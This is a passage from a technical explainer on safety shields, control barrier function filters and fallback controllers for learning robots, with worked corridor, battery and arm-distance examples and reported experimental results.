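4. It treats the combination as a game. The robot chooses an action, and then an opponent, the environment, chooses any result that the model allows. The robot loses if it ever enters a forbidden state.
5. The program finds the winning region, the set of states from which the robot can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does.

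Alechina and Logan, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, describe the last step as repeated deletion. The program starts with $W_0$, the set of all states that are not forbidden. On each pass it keeps only the states in which the robot has at least one safe action:

$$W_{i+1} = \{\, g \in W_i : \text{for some action } a,\ \delta(g,a,\ell) \in W_i \text{ for every result } \ell \,\}.$$

Here $\delta(g,a,\ell)$ is the state that follows when the robot takes action $a$ and the environment returns result $\ell$. When a pass deletes nothing, the remaining set is the winning region $W$. The shield then allows an action exactly when every state it can lead to is in $W$.

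The method needs no probabilities because it assumes the environment always responds in the worst possible way for the robot. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that such a shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, a violation could follow whatever the robot did next.

### A robot that must not run flat

Suppose a corridor has six cells, numbered 0 to 5, with a charger in cell 0. The robot can move one cell left or right, or wait, and each step uses one unit of its battery. The battery holds 10 units, and the charger fills it as soon as the robot arrives. The rule is "never be empty away from the charger":

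$$\Box(\text{empty} \rightarrow \text{at charger}).$$

The forbidden states are cells 1 to 5 with 0 units. The program then deletes further states, pass by pass.

| Pass | States deleted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cells 2 to 5 with 1 unit | Every action leaves the robot empty in cells 1 to 5 |
| 2 | Cells 3 to 5 with 2 units | Every action leads to a state deleted in pass 1 |
| 3 | Cells 4 and 5 with 3 units | Every action leads to a state deleted in pass 2 |
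| 4 | Cell 5 with 4 units | Every action leads to a state deleted in pass 3 |
| 5 | None | The robot can get back from every remaining state |

The robot in cell 1 with 1 unit survives the first pass because it can step left onto the charger. With $c$ for the cell and $b$ for the battery, the winning region is

$$W = \{(c,b) : b \ge c\},$$

so the robot must always have at least as many units as it needs to get home.

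Now suppose the robot is in cell 2 with 3 units and tries to move to cell 3. It would arrive with 2 units but need 3 to get back, so even if it turned round at once, it would run out in cell 1, one step short of the charger. The shield therefore blocks the move, but still allows the robot to go left or to wait once. A checker that tested only the constraint would have allowed the move, because the robot would not violate the constraint on arrival. Two steps later, blocking an action could no longer have prevented a violation.

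Next, suppose there is a door between cells 1 and 0. On each trip, it may hold the robot up for one step on the way back. The attempt still uses a unit of battery. A robot in cell 1 with 1 unit is no longer safe, because the environment can shut the door and leave it empty outside. With 2 units it can try again. The same argument then carries back along the corridor, so until the door has held the robot up, the winning region is

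$$b \ge c + 1 \quad \text{for cells 1 to 5}.$$

Once the door has caused its one delay, $b \ge c$ is enough for the rest of the trip. A robot in cell 2 with 3 units and the door still ahead of it is no longer allowed even to wait and has to turn back.

The door also puts cell 5 out of reach. The robot leaves the charger with 10 units and would arrive there with 5, but it now needs 6. If the robot has to visit the end of the corridor, the care home must buy a bigger battery or keep the door open.

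Alshiekh and colleagues describe a similar case, a water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds to limit wear. The level can rise by 6 litres in that time, so the shield blocks any attempt to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The game has 602 states, and their program computed the shield in less than a second.

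### Listing the safe actions or correcting the chosen one

In pre-shielding, the shield gives the learner a list of safe actions before each step, and the learner chooses from the list. In cell 2 with 3 units and no door, the list would be "left, wait". In post-shielding, the learner chooses freely, and the shield replaces the choice if it is unsafe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) notes that pre-shielding is simple to add to learning methods that already accept a list of forbidden actions. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides such a list automatically. Post-shielding works with almost any learner, but when the shield replaces an action, the learner doesn't see the result of the action it chose. Replacement does less harm if the learner ranks several actions and the shield takes the first safe one.

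Post-shielding also requires a decision about how to assign the reward. Suppose the learner chooses "right", the shield substitutes "left", and the robot collects a reward. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to "left", since that is what the robot did. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways to score the rejected choice. The learner can record a penalty for "right", which teaches it to avoid the move, or it can record the reward from "left", but then it may keep choosing "right" forever. Neither way makes the trained control policy safe on its own, so the shield has to stay on after training.

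A learning method that reliably finds the best control policy in an ordinary environment will still do so with a shield if the shield's rules stay fixed during training and the learner has access to the shield's internal state. If the shield picks replacements at random, the probabilities must stay fixed too. The shield and the world together then behave like one ordinary environment. In the corridor, the shield records whether the door has already delayed the robot. A robot without that information would sometimes be allowed to wait in cell 2 with 3 units and sometimes not, and it couldn't learn why. Many methods that train neural networks have no guarantee of finding the best policy, and this result doesn't give them one.

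A shield often speeds up learning because the robot spends less time on attempts that end in a crash. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tested this on six simulated grid worlds. In one with obstacles, a robot that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it could not crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps. But a shield does not direct the robot towards its goal. In a harder world, random movement reached the goal in only about 8 per cent of episodes with the shield and 1 per cent without it.

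Carr and colleagues also tested removing the shield. Over 5,000 training episodes, averaged over the six worlds, a robot without a shield broke its constraint in 3,153 episodes, while a robot with a shield never did. When the researchers switched the shield off abruptly after 1,000 episodes, the robot committed 1,867 violations during learning and 502 afterwards. When they phased it out gradually, the numbers fell to 27 and 5, so the robot had learned to avoid most violations without the shield, but not all.

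### A shield for a robot that takes spoken commands

*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) puts a shield behind a language model that controls a simulated four-legged robot. A person, or a second language model acting as planner, gives an instruction such as "trot slowly and turn left". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates the instruction into a 17-bit command that specifies which feet touch the ground now and next, the gait, one of 16 speed levels, and whether the robot turns, crouches or jumps. Another 20 bits describe the surroundings, including the type of ground, the slope, the distance to obstacles, the wind and the battery level.

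The constraints refer to these fields directly. For example,

$$\Box(\text{ground} = \text{slippery} \rightarrow \text{speed} \le 3)$$

limits the speed on slippery ground. Others forbid galloping on steep slopes and jumping on a low battery. The engineers can also write down assumptions about the world, for instance that the slope changes by at most two levels from one step to the next.

With 37 bits, there are about 137 billion combinations of command and surroundings. Before the robot starts, a program computes the shield using conditions such as "speed at most 3" instead of listing every combination. At each step, the finished shield looks up the current situation in a table and either passes the command on or replaces it, and none of the language models can bypass it.

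The researchers tested four versions of the robot in 120 simulated runs each. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, and included random changes of ground and other disturbances. Without the shield, the robots committed 495 violations, about one per run, when a person gave the instructions, and 560 when the planner did. The robots with the shield committed none.

In another comparison, having a language model explain each correction to the planner reduced the planner's repeated unsafe proposals by 59 per cent. Some still remained, so explanations cannot replace the shield.

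The shield took 0.095 of the 20 milliseconds available per step. Rodríguez and Sánchez report that the language model's translation took less than 4 milliseconds, much faster than a large model usually responds. On a real robot, the translation would probably be the bottleneck.

The shield also cut the robots' average speed by about a third in a test with vague or playful instructions, such as "let's dance like a kangaroo". The shield intervened at a rate of about 7 per cent, although the robots without it broke a constraint in fewer than one step in a thousand. A shield has to act before a violation occurs, which explains some of the difference, but this one may also have been more cautious than necessary.

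As with the Safety Chip, a count of zero shows only that the program worked as designed. Rodríguez and Sánchez call the work a first step and list difficulties that a physical robot would add, including sensor noise, the physics of foot contact with the ground, and errors from rounding measurements to a few levels. For example, if galloping is forbidden above slope level 8, a slope slightly too steep may be rounded down to 8, and the shield would then allow galloping.

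### Too many states, or infinitely many

The corridor has 56 states without the door. Recording whether the door has already delayed the robot nearly doubles that, to 111. Each further yes-or-no fact can double the number again, so 20 of them could multiply it by about a million. Computer scientists call this state explosion. The constraint contributes too, because the automaton can grow doubly exponentially with the length $n$ of the formula, as Alechina and Logan note. The worst case grows like $2^{2^n}$, which is 256 for $n = 3$ and about 4.3 billion for $n = 5$.

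Most practical constraints produce far smaller automata, and solving the game takes time proportional to its size. Engineers can also leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. Koenighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states, but add that real applications may need far more. A care home could compute separate shields for the battery and the medicine cupboard, but the two might conflict. If one allows only "go to the charger" and the other allows only "stay with the open cupboard", the robot has no permitted action.

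Speeds, angles and distances vary continuously, so an exact table of states would be infinite. Engineers can divide the range into cells, as SafeTap does. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) instead write constraints directly on the real numbers. Their simulated robot must cross an unknown area using only a lidar, a sensor that measures the distance to obstacles in a fixed set of directions. One constraint forbids a right turn if any reading is below a threshold, which the researchers calculate from the robot's shape and its largest turn. When the shield corrects an action, it looks for a safe one close to what the robot proposed.

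A shield like this can fail by running out of safe actions. Kim and colleagues therefore use a program to prove beforehand that, for every possible sensor reading and every possible state of the shield's memory, at least one action satisfies all the constraints. They call a shield that passes this check a proper shield.

The check revealed a problem that testing had missed in a constraint against going in circles. With the collision shield alone, some robots had swung back and forth in front of obstacles, so the researchers also forbade the robot to repeat a recent action in the same place. If the shield stores too many recent actions, it may forbid every available one. With a memory of 100 steps and 30 categories of action, the robot never ran out of safe actions in 500 test episodes, but the check proved that it could, so the researchers chose a shorter memory.

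For four trained control policies, the final shield reduced collisions from between 1 and 4 per cent of runs to none and slightly raised success rates. A policy tested without its lidar data collided in 78 per cent of runs. The shield, which still had the data, reduced this to about 1 per cent and raised the success rate from 22 to 69 per cent. The remaining collisions happened because obstacles can lie between the lidar's beams. Computing a correction quickly enough for real-time use remained an open problem.

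### When the robot cannot observe everything

If the shield has the wrong state for the robot, it can allow an unsafe action. Suppose the battery gauge may be off by one unit in either direction. A reading of 3 in cell 3 looks safe, but the true value could be 2. The shield therefore has to allow only actions that are safe in every state the robot might be in.

Carr and colleagues compute shields using a program that keeps a list of the states consistent with everything the robot has done and observed so far. After each action, the program works out which states the robot could now be in and removes any that don't match the new observation. The robot's history can make this list shorter than the latest reading alone would. For example, if the robot left the charger with a full battery three steps ago, it has 7 units left, whatever the gauge shows.

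This method requires the engineers to know which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. For a constraint that only forbids certain states, the model may even include transitions that never happen, although these make the shield more cautious. A missing transition can make the shield unsafe. If the list stays long, the shield may block nearly everything. Letting the robot look around before it goes on can then help. One of the simulated robots did this after the shield had blocked two of its moves.

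### When the model is wrong

A shield's guarantee is only as good as its model. Koenighofer and colleagues note that a shield does not protect against dangers its model omits.

The standard construction also stops restricting the robot once the environment does something the model rules out. Suppose the door in the corridor stays shut for two steps, although the model allows only one. In the game of Alshiekh and colleagues, the robot then wins automatically, so every action counts as safe from that point on. This is mathematically reasonable, because a shield's guarantees can cover only environments that fit its model, but Alechina and Logan call it a debatable choice. On a real robot, such a mismatch should trigger a fallback action and alert the staff, because that is when the robot most needs protection.

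Engineers can make the model more cautious, but this makes the robot less useful. If the model allowed the door to stay shut for nine steps, the robot could never leave the charger, because even a trip to cell 1 and back might empty the battery. An absolute shield restricts the robot as much for a door that jams once in ten years as for one that jams every day.

### Shields that allow some risk

A probabilistic shield takes likelihood into account. Suppose the door is shut with probability 0.1 each time the robot tries it, independently of earlier attempts. The door could then stay shut for any number of steps, so an absolute shield would keep the robot at the charger. But a robot that goes to cell 4 and straight back reaches the door with 3 units, enough for three attempts. It gets stranded with probability $0.1^3$, or one in a thousand. If it goes to cell 5, it has enough for only one attempt,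 and the risk is one in ten. A shield with a risk limit of 1 per cent would allow the first trip and block the second.

Koenighofer and colleagues tested this idea on a simulated delivery drone that the wind had a 5 per cent chance of pushing off course. They set the limit on the risk of a crash within the next 20 steps at 0, 3 or 5 per cent. With a limit of zero, the drone learned to fly round the buildings. With a limit of 3 or 5 per cent, it took a shorter route between them. It also learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or a limit of zero.

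Such limits apply to a fixed number of steps because even a tiny risk, repeated indefinitely, becomes a certainty. The usual probabilistic shields don't guarantee that the robot stays within the limit even over those steps. They allow an action if the robot could still stay within the limit by behaving as safely as possible afterwards. They apply the same test at the next step without counting the risk already taken, so the robot can take one acceptable risk after another. If the limit is 10 per cent and a shortcut carries a 10 per cent risk, the shield will let the robot take it four times, for a total risk of 34 per cent.

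Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe control policy unchanged. In their example, the robot ends up in one of two places with equal probability, and the total risk of failure may not exceed 50 per cent. In each place it can choose a safe action or one that leads to certain failure. A policy that takes the bad action in only one place meets the limit exactly, while one that takes it in both always fails. The shield observes only the place where the robot has ended up and has no information about what the robot would have done in the other. It must therefore either block a policy that meets the limit or allow one that does not.

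Heck and colleagues therefore settle for shields that guarantee the limit and allow as much as they can within it. Such a shield could permit the bad action in the first of the two places and always block it in the second. They build the shield gradually from records of what the robot has tried to do, which can take a lot of data.

All of these calculations assume that the engineers know the probabilities. If the robot has passed the door 100 times and always found it open, the door could still be shut 3 per cent of the time, because such a door would produce 100 open passes in a row about one time in twenty. A shield that took the data at face value would put the chance of a shut door at zero and reserve no spare battery for one. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single estimate with a range that contains the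 true probability with high confidence. Its shield assumes the worst value in the range and tracks how much of the allowed risk remains. In the paper's experiments, shields built on single estimates sometimes broke the safety limit. The robust shield is restrictive at first and allows more as the data accumulate.

That approach needs data from earlier runs or a simulator before learning begins. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead estimates the model while the robot learns, and updates the shield and the control policy together. The earlier convergence result depends on a fixed shield, which this method does not have.

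Other methods use a neural network to estimate the risk without a full model. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, train one to predict whether a whole sequence of actions, such as crossing a junction, will end safely. In simulated navigation, this made training considerably safer than checking single steps did, with similar task performance. The protection depends on the accuracy of the estimate, which is lowest early in training, when the robot knows least. *ProSh* (2025) states that the formal guarantee of a related method also depends on the accuracy of a learned risk estimate.

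### Keeping a limit throughout training, without a model

Nobody has a compact, reliable model of a humanoid robot's balance that would fit into a game of this kind. Mestres and colleagues avoid needing one by restricting how training may change the network, rather than blocking actions, so that the control policy stays within a safety limit from one update to the next.

Let $V_1(\theta)$ be the probability of a violation in an episode minus the permitted probability, so a negative value means that the policy is within the limit. Let $V_0(\theta)$ be the negative of the expected reward, which training tries to lower. At each update, the method chooses the direction $\xi$ in which to change the weights by solving

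$$\min_\xi \tfrac{1}{2}\|\xi + \nabla V_0(\theta)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha V_1(\theta) + \nabla V_1(\theta)^\top \xi + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2 \le 0,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. The first part keeps the change close to the one that would improve the task fastest. The second limits how fast the risk may rise. Suppose violations occur in 1 per cent of episodes and the limit is 5 per cent, so $V_1 = -0.04$. With $\alpha = 1$, the chosen direction may raise the risk at a rate of at most 0.04, and less once the last term is included. At the limit the risk may not rise at all, and above it the risk has to fall.

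The robot can only estimate these quantities from a finite number of episodes. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the first control policy is within the limit, then with high probability no later policy exceeds it by more than a small margin. The margin depends on sampling error and any systematic error in the estimates. If each update has a 0.00001 probability of producing estimates less accurate than assumed, the probability that 1,000 updates all stay within the margin is at least 99 per cent. Engineers can tighten the limit by the same margin to compensate. If the first policy is unsafe, which is likely for a humanoid that cannot walk yet, the proof shows only that the excess shrinks.

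The proof assumes that updates are small, that the risk changes smoothly with the weights, and that the problem above has a solution at every update. It also requires many episodes before each update, about 490 million for a network with 100,000 weights and invented but moderate values for the other quantities. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments used too few episodes and too large updates to meet the proof's conditions, and that they have no tight bounds on the systematic errors. They add that the robots were safer in practice than the proof suggests.

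They also had to change the constraint, because training tended to stall when the only signal was whether an episode contained a violation. Instead, they limited the expected number of unsafe steps, as in a CMDP. A low enough limit on that average also caps the share of episodes with any violation.

The team trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl. While walking, it had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres above the ground, stay within limits on how far it leaned, and keep its weight over its feet. In walking, the method led to far fewer violations than standard reinforcement learning, with similar reward. In squatting, it was also safer than two established methods for CMDPs. A plain penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well with the right weight, but that weight varied a great deal between tasks, and the researchers could not know it in advance.

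They also trained a small Crazyflie drone to fly to changing targets among obstacles, some of which moved towards it. The policies ran on the physical humanoid and drone without further training, and the drone dodged oncoming obstacles while staying inside its arena.

The robot explored only in simulation, where a fall does no harm, so the proof applies to violations in the simulator. If the robot kept learning in the care home, it would have to collect its episodes among the residents, including the few per cent in which the limit allows a violation.

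## Correcting motions in real time with a safety filter

A safety filter sits between the learned planner and the motors. It passes on safe commands unchanged and changes unsafe ones as little as possible. It suits a robot arm better than a shield, which picks from a limited list of actions, because the arm's motors accept any speed within their range and need a new command many times a second.

Like a shield, the filter has to act before the robot reaches a forbidden position. Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.3 metres from a resident. It is 0.5 metres away, moving towards the resident at $v = 1$ metre per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most $a = 2$ metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

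$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{1^2}{2 \times 2} = 0.25 \text{ m}.$$

Even if the robot brakes immediately, it stops 0.25 metres from the resident, which is 5 cm too close. Its state, which includes its speed, was therefore already unsafe even though its position was still permitted.

### The barrier condition

Engineers describe the safe set with a function $h$ that is zero or positive inside it and negative outside:

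$$C = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}.$$

The set is forward invariant if a robot that starts inside never leaves. A control barrier function (CBF) turns this into a test that the filter can apply to each command $u$:

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\gamma\, h(x).$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under the command, and $\gamma$ is a positive number called the gain. At the edge of the set, $h$ is zero, so the condition does not allow it to fall further. Inside the set, $h$ may fall at a rate of at most $\gamma h$. If it always falls at this maximum rate, then $h(t) = h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}$, which approaches zero but never becomes negative.

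To apply the test, the filter needs a model of how commands move the robot. The usual form is $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $f$ is the motion that happens without a command and $g$ is the effect of the command. By the chain rule,

$$\dot h(x,u) = \nabla h(x)^\top \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big),$$

so the condition is linear in $u$. The filter then looks for the permitted command closest to the proposed one:

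$$u^* = \arg\min_u \tfrac12 \|u - u_{\text{proposed}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) + \gamma h(x) \ge 0.$$

This is a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance under linear limits. Standard software solves one of this size in a millisecond or two. The guarantee also requires a function $h$ for which, in every safe state, the motors can deliver at least one command that passes the test, and finding such a function is the hard part.

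In one dimension the calculation is short. Let $d$ be the distance to a resident who is sitting still, and $u$ the robot's speed towards them, so that $d$ falls at the rate $u$. With $h = d - 0.3$ and a gain of 2 per second, the condition becomes

$$u \le 2\,(d - 0.3).$$

| Distance | Highest permitted speed | What happens to a proposed 0.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 1.0 m/s | It passes unchanged |
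| 0.4 m | 0.2 m/s | The filter cuts it to 0.2 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0 | The filter stops the approach |
| 0.25 m | −0.1 m/s | The robot backs away at 0.1 m/s |

The last row shows that the condition also brings a robot back if it has left the safe set. The filter does not change sideways motion. At 0.4 metres, it reduces a command of 0.6 m/s towards the resident and 0.3 m/s to the side to 0.2 m/s towards them, with the sideways speed unchanged.

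### Delays, brakes and people who move

The derivation assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously. In practice the robot holds each command for an interval $T$, during which $h$ falls by $uT$. At the highest permitted speed, $h$ shrinks to $(1 - \gamma T)\,h$, which stays positive only if $T$ is below $1/\gamma$, here half a second. With an interval of 0.6 seconds, a robot that starts at 0.8 metres and moves at 1.0 m/s ends 0.2 metres from the resident. Filters usually update their commands far more often than that, so old measurements are a bigger concern. If the robot updates its map of the room 40 times a second, a person walking at 1.2 m/s covers 3 cm between updates.

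The example also treats speed as something the robot can change instantly. To follow the limit $u = 2h$ all the way in, it has to slow down at a rate of $2u$. At 1.0 m/s that is 2 metres per second squared, exactly what its brakes can manage, so the engineers would have to cap its speed at 1.0 m/s. A gain of 10 would allow 1.0 m/s at only 0.4 metres and demand five times as much braking. A sounder method puts the stopping distance into the function itself:

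$$h = d - 0.3 - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The filter then limits acceleration instead of speed, and a robot moving at 1 m/s must begin to brake 0.55 metres from the resident.

If the resident moves towards the robot at speed $w$, the limit becomes $u \le 2(d - 0.3) - w$. At a distance of 0.4 metres and $w = 0.5$ m/s, the robot must retreat at 0.3 m/s or more. If its arm can retreat at only 0.2 m/s, no available command satisfies the limit.

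### Keeping a verified way to stop

Writing down a suitable $h$ for a whole arm with many joints is difficult. Engineers can instead check one plan at a time and accept it only if the robot could still stop safely from every point on it. Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024), in *RAIL*, built an early filter of this kind for networks trained by imitation. In their maze tests it worked as follows:

1. The network proposes the next 32 actions, of which the robot is to carry out the first 16.
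2. The filter calculates all the space that the robot could sweep through during those 16 actions, including between the listed positions, and checks it for obstacles.
3. It searches for a stopping manoeuvre that begins where the 16 actions end.
4. If both checks succeed, the robot carries out the actions and the filter stores the manoeuvre. If either fails, the robot follows the manoeuvre stored earlier.

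From any point on an accepted plan, the robot can finish the checked actions and then stop. A robot that starts with a verified stop therefore always has one available.

In the smaller of two simulated mazes, the network alone always reached the goal, but only 15 per cent of its runs were safe, meaning that it neither hit a wall nor broke a speed limit. The filter raised this to 97 per cent. The stopping planner, steering for the goal on its own, reached it safely in 58 per cent of runs. The gain from the filter was this large partly because the researchers deliberately trained the network on paths that collided with walls. On a harder task, moving a can among clutter, the filter raised the rate of safe success from 58 to 68 per cent for one type of network but lowered it from 62 to 58 per cent for another. The filter prevented every collision in these simulations.

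RAIL's guarantee assumes that the filter has the true positions of the robot and obstacles and can predict where the robot will be when the next plan starts. The guarantee also requires an upper limit on each joint's acceleration, which the team took from the demonstrations and raised slightly. In a trial with a physical arm among wine glasses, they assumed all obstacles stayed still.

A predictive filter searches for a new plan at every step instead of only accepting or rejecting one. The plan's first action must be as close as possible to the proposed command, and the plan must obey all limits and end in a set of states where the robot can remain safely forever. A valid plan will then also exist at the next step, because the robot can use the rest of the old plan and add one more action that keeps it in the set.

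The simplest such set contains the states in which the robot stands still. A robot that must be able to stop within a very short plan moves slowly, so Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, trained a neural network to estimate a larger set. For each position of an arm and each direction of motion, the network gives the highest speed from which the arm can still come to rest within its limits. They tested several controllers on a simulated arm that had to reach a point close to a ball and the floor, from 400 random starting positions. A controller that planned 15 steps ahead, with no condition on where the plan ended, failed in almost 70 per cent of tests. Requiring a standstill at the end prevented all failures, but a combined measure of the arm's distance from the target and its effort was more than 30 per cent above the lowest possible. With 45-step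 plans, the learned set and a generous safety margin, the team's best method failed in under 2 per cent of tests, and the same measure was about 18 per cent above the lowest possible.

The learned set doesn't quite have the property that the proof requires. The team's program found no way to stay inside the set from 0.91 per cent of 100,000 states sampled near its edge. Lunardi and colleagues therefore prove their results from weaker conditions. The weakest requires only that whenever the arm can reach the set in some number of steps, it can also reach it at a later step. This condition failed for 0.02 per cent of the sampled states.

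They also add a safe abort. If the program can't find a new plan, the arm follows its last one to a state in the learned set and then comes to rest. This works as long as the network never overestimates how fast the arm can safely move, which the safety margin makes less likely but can't rule out. A physical six-joint arm followed a box in a person's hand past obstacles without violating any constraints. Because of friction in the joints, the controller worked from its own predictions instead of the measured positions, so the trial gives little evidence of how well it corrects errors. The team leaves the method's use as a filter for learned planners to future work.

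### Switching to a trusted controller

Engineers can also leave the learned controller's commands unchanged and take control away from it when necessary. In the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha, a decision module switches to a simple, verified controller whenever the robot comes close to the edge of its safe region. *GURU* lists later uses in aircraft and spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the verified controller doesn't need the learned one's abilities. On a robot that delivers meals, it might only steer back to the middle of the corridor and slow down. It should be a different kind of program, since *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicate learned components can share the same design faults.

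The learned controller may stay in charge only while the trusted controller is certain to be able to recover. If engineers underestimate the region where this holds, the robot switches too early and loses much of the benefit of learning. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) certify pieces of this region in advance for different conditions. While the robot drives, the decision module combines the pieces that apply at that moment. On a path-following wheeled robot, the check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. It kept the robot safe when the researchers introduced faults and when a network trained by imitation was driving.

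Jäger and colleagues chose switching partly because of weaknesses in CBF filters. Near the edge of the safe set, small fluctuations can turn the correction on and off rapidly, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the motors. Blending the two controllers' commands would be smoother, but the commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left around a resident and the other steers right, the averaged command sends the robot straight ahead. However, switching stops the robot's progress on its task while the trusted controller is in charge, whereas a filter may need to change only one component of the motion.

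### Protecting the whole arm, the held object and moving things

Earlier filters for vision-language-action models, such as AEGIS, guarded only the gripper, so the elbow could still sweep the diary off the table. Several filters from 2026 cover more of the arm without retraining the network.

The filter in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) builds $h$ from camera and lidar data while the robot works. It marks the occupied cells in a three-dimensional grid and solves Poisson's equation. The solution is zero on the surface of every obstacle and rises smoothly in the free space between them. The filter applies the CBF condition at hundreds of points spread over the arm. To protect the arm's surface between those points, it treats every obstacle as slightly larger than it is. When the gripper grasps an object, the filter adds points for that object. A grid with 1 cm cells throughout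 would take about 260 milliseconds per update, so the filter uses 3 cm cells for the whole space and 1 cm cells only around the task, which takes 8.5 milliseconds.

*WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) fits a smooth distance function to each part of the arm and each object in the scene, and also includes any object the robot has grasped. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) uses an approximation that takes less computation, with five ellipsoids around the gripper, wrist and forearm and one around a single named hazard. A tracking program shifts the hazard's ellipsoid as the hazard moves.

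All three used the π0.5 network and SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with an obstacle near the target or in the robot's way. Each ran 1,600 episodes per version. The table gives results without and with the filter. Safe success means the robot completed the task without a collision.

| Filter | What counts as a collision | Episodes without a collision | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
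| Wilkinson and colleagues | Visible overlap, or an obstacle that moves without recorded contact | 23.1% → 91.2% | 18.3% → 52.1% |
| Zhen and colleagues | Any object unrelated to the task moves more than 1 cm | 21.3% → 97.4% | 19.0% → 59.4% |
| Agarwal | The named hazard moves more than 1 mm | 16.6% → 73.0% | 15.1% → 51.7% |

The definitions and the information given to the filters differ between rows, so comparing the rows doesn't rank the three methods, but the gain within each row is large. When the filter didn't protect the held object, the rate of collision-free episodes fell from 97.4 to 77.5 per cent in Zhen and colleagues' tests and from 91.2 to 76.7 per cent in Wilkinson and colleagues'. In Zhen and colleagues' tests, the rate was 68.4 per cent when the filter protected the gripper and the held object but not the rest of the arm.

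With Zhen and colleagues' filter, 38 per cent of episodes ended without a collision but with the task unfinished, compared with about 2 per cent for the network alone. So in almost half of the additional collision-free episodes, the robot didn't finish its task.

Agarwal also tested hazards that moved in a small circle, back and forth, or away over 5 to 30 cm. On average across these and a stationary hazard, collisions fell from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent of episodes, and safe success rose from 29.4 to 50.4 per cent. The collision rate fell from 53.9 to 13.2 per cent when counting only actual contact between robot and hazard. However, the hazards moved at 5 cm per second, and a person walks more than 20 times as fast. The tracker measures the hazard's position every quarter of a second, and a walking person covers about 30 cm in that time.

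With Agarwal's filter, a small physical arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes and completed the task in 11. Without the filter, it touched the hazard in 11 of 16 and completed the task in 13. Wilkinson and colleagues ran their filter 150 times a second on a larger arm whose network had learned to put a banana in a bowl with no obstacles around. In one long trial, a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way, and the arm completed the task twice while $h$ stayed positive. This shows that the method can run in real time, but one trial isn't enough to establish a failure rate.

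A mathematically correct filter should allow no collisions, but some still occurred. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles that no sensor had observed, objects slipping in the gripper, and quirks of the simulator. Poor perception accounts for only part of Agarwal's remaining collisions. In the test where the hazard moved 30 cm away, giving the filter the hazard's exact shape and motion lowered the collision rate only from 22.4 to 18.4 per cent. The filter also did not protect the elbow and upper arm, only approximated how each part of the arm would move, and sometimes found no permitted command.

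Another gap occurs at the moment of grasping. Zhen and colleagues prove that the robot stays in its safe set before and after a grasp, but their proof doesn't cover the grasp itself. If a plate's rim is touching a glass when the gripper closes on the plate, the rim becomes part of the robot's shape, which puts the robot outside its new safe set. Wilkinson and colleagues rely on the CBF condition to bring the robot back in, as in the 0.25-metre row of the earlier table.

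### When no command is permitted

Suppose the arm is between a resident and a shelf. The resident is 0.4 metres away and leaning in at 0.5 m/s, so the arm has to retreat at 0.3 m/s or more. The shelf behind it is 0.35 metres away. If the same minimum distance and gain apply there, the arm may move towards the shelf at no more than 0.1 m/s, so no speed satisfies both limits. Jäger and colleagues warn that a CBF filter can also itself bring a robot into such a position, because it accounts only for the current moment.

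The designers have to decide in advance what the robot does then. Agarwal's program carries out the network's original command, so the protection disappears exactly when the situation is most difficult. Agarwal lists a certified fallback as future work. Zhen and colleagues let the filter loosen every condition by the same amount $\delta$, at a heavy penalty:

$$\dot h_i(x,u) \ge -\gamma h_i(x) - \delta, \qquad \delta \ge 0.$$

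The program then always has a solution, but the proof holds only while $\delta$ is zero. When the arm is between the resident and the shelf, the smallest possible $\delta$ is 0.1, and the arm retreats at 0.2 m/s, a compromise that treats the resident and the shelf as equally important. If the engineers allow only the shelf's condition to be relaxed, the arm retreats at 0.3 m/s and keeps the full limit for the resident, but it may scrape the shelf. A filter like RAIL's already has a verified stop for such cases, but it relies on the assumption that obstacles stay still, which is false when a person is leaning towards the arm.

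### When stopping is the danger

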